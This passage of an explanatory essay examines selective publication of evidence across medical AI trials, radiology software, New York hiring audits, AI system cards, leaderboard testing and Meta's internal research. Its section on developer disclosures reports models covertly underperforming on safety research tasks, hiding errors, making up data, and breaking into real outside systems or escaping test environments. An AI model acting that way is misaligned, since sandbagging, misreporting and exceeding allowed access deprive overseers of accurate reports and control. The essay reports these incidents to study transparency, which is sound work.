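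Al-Durra and colleagues also tested whether industry funding made a difference. Companies had left 15 of their 38 trials unpublished (39.5%), compared with 135 of 518 for other sponsors (26.1%; p = 0.07). Most of the company trials were American, and American trials of all kinds went unpublished more often. After adjustment for country and other features, the evidence for an industry effect was weaker still (p = 0.30). However, with only 38 company trials, the test was more likely to miss a real gap of this size than to detect it, so the result doesn't settle whether industry funding matters.

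Late registration can make a count like this one understate how many trials go unpublished. Only 163 of the 556 trials (29%) were registered before they started, and 35% of those went unpublished, compared with 24% of the trials registered late. Al-Durra and colleagues suggest that some researchers registered late because a journal required it, by which time they already had a paper to publish. Including such trials lowers the unpublished share. The difference between the two groups was not significant after adjustment, but 35% is probably the better estimate of how often trials go unpublished.

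Ten of the 150 unpublished trials had no results to report because they were withdrawn, which on this registry means they stopped before enrolling anyone. Researchers who stopped trials early most often blamed difficulty recruiting people or a lack of money. But 105 of the 150 were marked as completed, and Al-Durra and colleagues could not tell whether these went unpublished because the technology had failed, the researchers had lost interest or journals had rejected the papers. Neither they nor Maru and colleagues knew what the missing studies had found, so neither count can show publication bias.

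### Radiology software without a published study

A hospital choosing software wants to know about the products on offer, including those with no registered study. Radiology products are easy to count because vendors need a certificate, the CE mark, to sell medical software in Europe. In 2020, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues found 100 certified AI products for reading medical images, but no peer-reviewed paper on 64 of them (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2021).

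In a follow-up also called *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) counted 173 products on sale in March 2023, 66% of which had at least one peer-reviewed paper. The share rose most among the 85 products in both counts, from 39% to 81%. Much of the evidence missing in 2020 was therefore late or did not exist yet, so its absence does not show that anyone hid it.

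That still left about 59 products with no published evidence. Outsiders know more about these than they usually do about AI products, because European rules require a vendor to supply clinical evidence to get its certificate, even though that evidence is not public. The hospital is in much the same position as Grossman's apple buyer, who knows that the seller has counted the apples. It can ask for the file, and it has reason to worry if the vendor refuses.

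For most products, though, an outside body has reviewed and accepted the evidence, so the vendor's file is unlikely to show a serious problem. (Under the older rules, vendors could certify some low-risk products themselves.) A small company may also see little point in spending months on a paper when it already has its certificate. But a file that satisfies a certifier may not answer a hospital's question, such as how the software performs on the hospital's own scanners and patients.

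Antonissen and colleagues classed 45% of the 421 newer papers as independent because they found no sign of the vendor in the author list, funding or disclosures. Most of the papers (57%) tested how accurately the software worked by itself, and only about 24% looked at whether it changed doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. They did not compare the results of independent and vendor-linked papers, so their figures don't show whether the latter report better results.

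A later review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps in the evidence for lung cancer screening software. Britain's lung screening programme already has AI read scans alongside radiologists, and Germany's 2024 rules require computer-assisted detection on every screening scan. The review found no peer-reviewed studies of six of the 16 products on sale. The other ten shared 60 studies, of which 27 were independent of the vendor, only four tested the software on patients as they came in, and none measured whether patients did better.

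The lack of patient outcomes may have little to do with selective publication. Many European countries are only now introducing lung screening, and studies of cancer deaths take years. Outsiders could judge this more easily if they could see what vendors had submitted. In 2021 van Leeuwen and colleagues expected a European device database to open that year. Five years later, according to the lung-screening review, the database had not yet been filled and lacked details of how vendors had tested their products.

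### What a registered plan lets readers check

The lung-screening review recommends breast screening as a model and points to MASAI, a Swedish trial. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or, as usual, by two radiologists. The trial's ClinicalTrials.gov entry listed its main outcome as the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed, so a system that overlooked dangerous tumours should have a higher rate of them.

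Interval cancers take a long time to count, so the trial reported other results first. Interim findings showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, as ecancer noted in its January 2026 report on the trial. The registry showed that the most important safety result was still to come, but a hospital manager who saw only the interim findings might have taken them as the trial's conclusion. If the safety result had never appeared, anyone who had checked the registry could have asked why.

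In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* in *The Lancet*. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another result was more impressive. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method. If the researchers had presented that as their main outcome, readers could have found the switch by checking the registry entry.

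The plan also helps readers interpret the null result. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than the usual method. A reader who did not know this might mistake the lack of a significant reduction in interval cancers for a failure.

### New York's hiring audits

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain kinds of software to screen job applicants. They must have an independent auditor check the software every year for racial and gender bias, and must post a summary of the results on their websites.

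The audits report impact ratios. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, under the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. With help from follow-up emails, they found audits from 18 employers, about 5%. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the result is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

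The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some do not use such software. Others use it but are not required to publish an audit, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other judgements, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its tool fits that description, and nobody else can formally challenge the decision. Two companies could use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one.

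There is more reason here than in the health studies to suspect that the results affect whether an audit is published. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, a risk that an employer with a good audit doesn't have to worry about. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not posting at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad audit not to post it.

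Only nine of the 386 ratios in the early audits were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers were following that advice. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down its audit before the students began looking, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. Wright and colleagues say that none of this proves publication bias. The employer may have stopped using the tool, for example, and it did not reply when they asked.

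The suppression looks less complete in a larger collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is roughly compatible with the early reports, which averaged about 30 ratios each. If nine in every 386 ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all audits that size would contain at least one. Some employers clearly publish unwelcome figures, but whether they publish them as often as welcome ones is unknown, because nobody has a list of all the audits carried out.

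Audits can also disappear after publication. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the tool. The city had no central collection of audits, and employers or auditors sometimes posted the new audit at the old one's web address, erasing the earlier figures.

Even a published audit may omit important data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, so the ratios excluded them. For audits that gave the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all of the excluded applicants belonged to the group in question. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the share falls to 28% if the excluded applicants resemble the others. A few audits used invented data, including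 randomly generated applicant scores. This is design bias rather than publication bias, and an employer could introduce it while still obeying the order to publish.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how well the city enforced Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one possible violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Thirty-two companies are too few to give a rate for the whole city, but the findings make it hard to believe that nearly every employer without an audit fell outside the law's scope.

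The department relied on complaints, and STMicro's *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that it received two in two years. That is unsurprising, since applicants are unlikely to complain about software that nobody told them about. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on the blog of a firm that carries out these audits, that the department has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

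Stricter enforcement might lead employers to publish more audits, but outsiders would still need a way to tell whether a missing audit was withheld or never done. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit each audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep all of them, including old ones, on a public page. That would stop employers from quietly replacing a bad audit with a better one. It would not reveal which employers had decided the law did not apply to them, unless they also had to file a statement saying so.

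## What AI developers report from their own tests

Chatbot developers do most of the testing themselves, whereas employers covered by New York's hiring law must hire an outside auditor for their software. Developers report the results in a system card, usually on the day they release the model. Customers and journalists depend on the card because little else about the model's safety is available that day.

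### Who decides what a system card contains

A card for a leading model can run to hundreds of pages. It typically covers how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily users can trick it, and how much it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Recent cards also report whether the model deceives people. Many include a section on tests by a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation often given access by the developer.

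The developer chooses most of the tests reported in a model's card and can influence even the parts that outsiders write. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, drafted a summary of its findings for the card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it, according to a note above the published version (METR, 2026). METR took no payment and approved the final wording, so there is no reason to think the summary is false, but readers of the card cannot compare it with the draft.

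METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators scores on 212 benchmarks, or standard tests, for an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Whoever chooses which scores to include in a system card already knows how the model did on each benchmark, though few readers would want to see all 212.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests its chatbot's medical advice on four sets of questions. The chatbot does badly on one set, which staff judge to be faulty and drop. They try six versions of the chatbot and keep the one with the lowest rate of serious errors, 1.7%. Only then do they agree that anything under 2% is acceptable. The card accurately reports an error rate of 1.7% against a limit of 2%, but it omits the dropped set, the other five versions and the fact that staff set the limit after seeing the results. The product has no users yet, so nobody knows how many patients will follow its bad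 advice.

Some decisions to drop a test may be sensible, since staff should drop faulty tests. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer dropped a test because it was faulty or because its results were unwelcome.

Someone who sees the underlying material can also catch plain mistakes. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models together. In its February 2026 report, it cited a survey of its staff to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one survey question as a negative answer. METR also criticised the survey's size and wording, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. The report also relied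 heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, and METR's updated review did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Outsiders seldom learn how many versions of a model a developer tried, but they did for one public leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

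*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) analysed about two million contests between models on Chatbot Arena. It found that the site let a small group of developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The researchers asked the anonymous models who had made them, and traced 27 private versions to Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google and Amazon also used private testing heavily.

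In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers then entered two identical copies of a model on the real site. The copies received scores 17 points apart, with other companies' models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

Most of the simulated 100-point gain seems to come from real differences between versions rather than luck, though one pair of identical copies is thin evidence. The best of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Two identical copies differ only by luck, typically by 1.13 standard deviations, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that luck has a standard deviation of about 15 points. Luck of that size would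 add only 23 points to the best of ten.

LMArena, which runs the site, also objected that a developer who tests more models and releases the best one is offering a better model, and that this is not unfair. It added that it lists scores only for models the developer releases, and that new votes keep coming in afterwards, so the effect of early luck on a score fades.

New votes on LMArena can correct for a lucky score, but only if the developer releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 with a second-place score that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. New votes also can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please voters.

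Developers still test unreleased models on LMArena. In August 2025, Google tested an image model there under the name "nano-banana" before announcing it. LMArena is now a company that sells evaluations, and its customers include AI developers, so it has a financial reason to please them.

Leaderboard votes measure what people like, which may have little to do with safety. But developers can also test any number of model versions for safety, and they run those tests on their own computers, where no outside site records them.

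### The results most often missing

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored AI developers on openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, compared with 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use.

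The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score, 14. IBM's 95 shows that a high score is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses, so it has less to disclose about how its products affect lonely teenagers than a company with a popular chatbot.

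The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rates some companies differently from the Stanford index. It used language models to score the documentation of 50 AI models, and xAI scored among the highest, at about 80%. The Atlas gives most weight to whether a developer's documents address a list of safety and technical topics, while the Stanford index also covers the company's data, workers and users. A developer can therefore look open or secretive depending on what an auditor measures. The largest gaps the Atlas found were in documentation of deception, hallucinations and child safety.

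Even a thorough system card may not describe the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that most cards concentrate on the model and omit other parts, such as access controls and logging. A child talking to a companion chatbot, for example, is using the model together with an age check, a memory of past conversations and a content filter, and any of these could fail without changing the model's test scores. The paper also notes that few developers update their cards to record failures after release.

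A card published on release day cannot contain an incident rate, but a later report could. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* examined how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models, and found uneven progress. Companies can count some of these effects. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This disclosure was valuable, but it did not include how many of those people the chatbot helped or harmed. Outsiders could track that number only if OpenAI measured it the same way every few months and published it even when it got worse.

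### What METR saw at Anthropic

When a developer withholds results, outsiders can rarely compare what it knew with what it published. METR could do this in 2026 for one question, which was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI helps with the research. The question concerns the company's own use of AI rather than harm to customers, but it is relevant here because METR read both the private and public versions of a safety report, much as Turner and colleagues could read both the FDA's files and the journals.

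METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay them but gave them free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks for which success can be clearly defined. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. AP (2026) opened its story with the doubled speed, and few readers will remember how wide the range was.

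In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The redacted material included measurements taken during training, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to say when a redaction mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

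Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers speed up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason is better than most, since anyone who worries about AI research moving too fast should not want a guide to making it faster. But a company also has a commercial reason to keep such a guide from its rivals. Both reasons apply to the same paragraphs, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than safety required.

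METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so this was not publication bias, and the reason may have been mundane. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR reported it.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors in nearly the same words. In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that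 one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty is this large. This is a mild case of selective reporting, but it matters because the company's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its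 overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Other reviews that year went more smoothly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing, and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. So heavy redaction is not routine. However, a vetoed review would not appear among these examples. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

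### Bad news that developers volunteered

AI developers also publish findings that make them look bad. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend). Its models hid errors and made up data, among other things, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

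Two months later, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks described as either safety research or research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company could not find the exact cause. It added that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

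This finding also matters for the file-drawer effect. If a laboratory uses such a model to test a new safeguard and gets a null result, the reason may be only that the model did not try very hard.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four embarrassing incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real outside companies or organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier, an automatic filter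 for dangerous content.

These disclosures show that developers don't hide everything unfavourable, but some are stronger evidence of candour than others. A company whose model has broken into someone else's computers may gain by disclosing it first, because the owner could find out. OpenAI's November result and the eleven-month gap are stronger evidence, because outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering either.

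Developers' reports on their own tests give very little indication of how much remains undisclosed. A developer that publishes six incidents may have found seven or seventy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report and thought better of the company for it, but his approval presumed that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot verify this from the report alone.

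Outsiders could roughly estimate how many failures a developer has left undisclosed by using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer has disclosed 12 failures of a chatbot. Independent testers who have not seen the list find 20, of which 5 are on it, so the developer disclosed a quarter of what they found. If it also disclosed a quarter of all failures, there are 48 in total and 36 are missing from its list. The true number is probably higher, since both groups tend to notice the most conspicuous failures. The method also can't separate the failures a developer hid from those it never found. But it would at least show whether a developer discloses most of what others find or almost none of it.

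### What the law makes public

Until recently, developers could choose how much to publish. The European Union and California now have rules on the most powerful models, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three sets of rules require developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to officials.

| | European Union: AI Act | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
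|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in force |
| For the public | A summary of the training data; for companies that signed a voluntary code, a summary of the safety report where needed | A safety framework, and for each new model a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Largely as in California |
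| For officials | Technical documents on request, full safety reports under the code, and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

California's law comes closest to requiring a system card. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about such risks. But it does not have to list every test it ran or every version it tried, so the developer in the medical example could have published the same card.

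California's law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This excludes a companion chatbot that makes millions of people slightly lonelier and an AI scribe that invents an instruction to take aspirin. A model breaking into a company's computers would probably not count as a critical safety incident either if nobody was hurt. Anthropic's disclosures therefore seem to have gone beyond what the law requires.

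The European duty to report serious incidents is broader, since it includes serious harm to one person's health. Those reports go to the authorities, and the public has no right to see them. California likewise exempts incident reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. Partnership on AI warns that recent legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly favour this kind of private disclosure. It allows a company to tell a regulator about a weakness that attackers could exploit if it were public, but it gives no information to a hospital or a parent choosing a product.

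Legal scrutiny can also make companies less willing to disclose bad news. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has good reason to investigate, but a developer that had not disclosed a similar incident would face less scrutiny unless someone discovered it.

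California's redaction rules offer some protection against the suppression of negative results. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a dispute arises later, investigators will have a dated document to compare with the public one.

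## What internal documents and former employees reveal

School districts, families and most American states have sued Meta over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on teenagers. The lawsuits have forced Meta to hand over internal records, which outsiders can compare with its public statements. Former employees have supplied more records. Outsiders can use them to follow a single study from design to cancellation, which they can't do with a count of missing papers. But most of the records reached the public through Meta's opponents, who chose what to quote.

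### Project Mercury

In late 2019 researchers at Meta designed an experiment, called Project Mercury, to study how the company's apps affect their users. With help from the survey company Nielsen, they planned to ask a random group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. They would combine questionnaires with records from the apps and participants' phones to measure well-being, political polarisation, news consumption and everyday social contact. The researchers thought this design was much better than that of outside research.

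In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they compared themselves with others less.

Meta then stopped the project and did not publish the pilot. Internally, the company said that bad press about it had biased what participants reported. Clegg, the head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". One employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if the results were bad and Meta withheld them, a leak might make it look like the tobacco companies, which had known that cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves.

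These details come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for several school districts filed in November 2025. The lawyers quoted fragments of Meta's documents that helped their clients. The documents were not public at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The lawyers' account of the pilot omits the number of participants and the size of the changes, so readers cannot judge how strong the result was.

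Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

The lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. They then asked the same about anxiety, and Facebook answered "No" both times. The pilot doesn't quite prove those answers false, because the senators asked about teenage girls and the lawyers do not say that any took part. Still, a candid company would have mentioned that it had just run an experiment on Facebook use and depression.

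### Could expectations explain the result?

The weakness Meta objected to is real. Participants in such a study can't be blinded, because they know whether they have given up Facebook. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect to feel better without it, and may then report feeling better even if nothing has changed.

No deactivation study can remove this problem entirely, but researchers can find out how much it matters by randomising what participants expect. Half could read an article on the harms of social media and the other half an article on its benefits. If the first group improved much more after quitting, expectations would explain much of the improvement. Asking people beforehand what they expect is less conclusive, because those who expect relief may be the ones Facebook was actually hurting.

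Researchers can also use measures that depend less on opinion, such as how late at night people use their phones. Mercury's design already included phone records. Unlike outsiders, Meta could also change what some users saw without telling them. If people who saw fewer posts that invite comparison became less anxious, expectations could hardly explain it.

A later experiment suggests that the pilot was right about the direction of the effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, who worked with Meta to study the 2020 election, also asked people who had left Facebook about their emotions. Their 2025 working paper reported that people who left for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. That would be 0.6 of a point on a questionnaire like the one in the loneliness example. Expectations may have contributed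 to this result too, but nobody thought the problem serious enough to abandon the study.

The problem also did not require Meta to abandon Mercury, since the usual response to a flawed pilot is a better design. Meta's researchers knew when they designed the experiment that participants would know they had quit Facebook and would have read the news. If the pilot had found that people felt worse without Facebook, the bad press would have made that finding more convincing, and Meta would have had good reason to continue. The decision to stop therefore looks like publication bias, even if everyone who made it sincerely believed the objection.

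In 2026, jurors in Tennessee's case against Meta saw a 2022 chat in which Thomas Wynter, a senior researcher at the company, mentioned "deprivation studies" that showed gains in well-being from not using Facebook. In another message he wrote that he felt he was in "a tobacco company strategy meeting". Asked about this under oath, he said he had probably been trying to guilt his manager into giving him more engineers (MLex, 2026). Because people exaggerate in chats with colleagues, Wynter's messages are decent evidence that Meta's staff knew of such studies, but weaker evidence about why the company did not publish them.

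### The documents Frances Haugen copied

The best-known leak of Meta's research came in 2021, a year after Mercury's pilot, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*. They included 2019 surveys of teenagers on Instagram. In one survey of 2,503 people aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram.

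Meta replied that the newspaper had singled out the worst results. One slide covered twelve problems, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For eleven of them, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. The exception was body image, which made the headlines. The complaint is fair, because journalists who report one outcome out of twelve are reporting selectively, as researchers sometimes do.

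Meta also published copies of the slides with annotations that played down the conclusions, which upset the researchers. According to the school districts' brief, one of them wrote that the company was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent".

Meta discounted such surveys because they cannot show cause. It was right that they can't, since a teenager who blames Instagram for feeling unattractive doesn't know how she would have felt without it. The standard way to find out is a randomised experiment, but Meta had stopped one the year before, rejecting it because participants had opinions about Facebook.

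The brief also describes a possible case of selective outcome reporting. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", such as losing control of the time they spent or losing sleep over it. Internally, researchers classed 3.1% of users as having severe problems and 55% as having mild ones. Meta's published paper gave 3.1% as an upper bound on problematic use. The researchers may have thought that only severe cases counted as problematic use, and a category that includes more than half of users may not mean much. But readers could not judge this for themselves, because the paper left out the 55% figure. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, put the share at 12.5%. The lawyers write that Meta has never published it.

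### Lawyers in the research process

Haugen's leak seems to have changed how Meta handled research as well as how the public saw the company. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. They included slides from November 2021, a few weeks after Haugen testified, with advice for staff who studied sensitive topics. According to the slides, researchers could involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would keep their messages confidential, and could avoid words such as "illegal" when describing their findings.

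The employees' most serious allegation concerns children in virtual reality. Jason Sattizahn, who studied safety for Meta's headset division, and a colleague interviewed a family in Germany. A teenage boy told them that adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn says a manager then ordered the recording and notes deleted. The internal report that followed mentioned German families' fear of such approaches but left out the boy's account.

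Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its headset division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That requirement could explain why Meta erased a recording, but not why it would leave the allegation out of a report that named nobody.

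Sattizahn repeated his account under oath in 2026. He told a New Mexico jury that Meta had assigned him a lawyer who was present at every stage of his research and had the final word on it. In August he told a Tennessee jury about the request to delete data in Germany, according to MLex (2026). In *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*, Yuan (2026) reported that a former researcher had accused the company of unethically interfering with its own studies.

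Another judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the states' trial in Oakland, California, was more cautious about what Sattizahn could know, noting that he was not a senior employee and had not been at Meta for long. She told the states to stick to specific incidents and called their attempt to impugn the whole research process "inappropriate". She had also reviewed one claim of privilege by a Meta lawyer, found it wrong, and said the lawyer should take an ethics course.

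The strongest evidence about Meta's lawyers comes from four Meta documents dated November 2022 to July 2023, and does not depend on Sattizahn. In 2025 the District of Columbia, which was suing Meta separately, asked a court for the documents, which Meta had handed over by mistake and then taken back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them in private and described them in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their work that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In a third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives on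 teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed legal advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had. Meta called the exchanges routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025). That reply leaves open whether lawyers blocked studies before they produced any findings.

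In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to overturn the order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had supported Meta's appeal. The court held only that Williams had made no clear and indisputable error, which does not mean it agreed with her.

### What the 2026 settlement settles

Meta and the states suing it announced a deal on 26 August 2026, just over a week into their trial in Oakland. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion. The minimum is $12.1 billion, according to CyberInsider, and the final sum depends partly on whether rival platforms accept similar terms. The California Attorney General said the proposed settlement still needed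 the court's approval.

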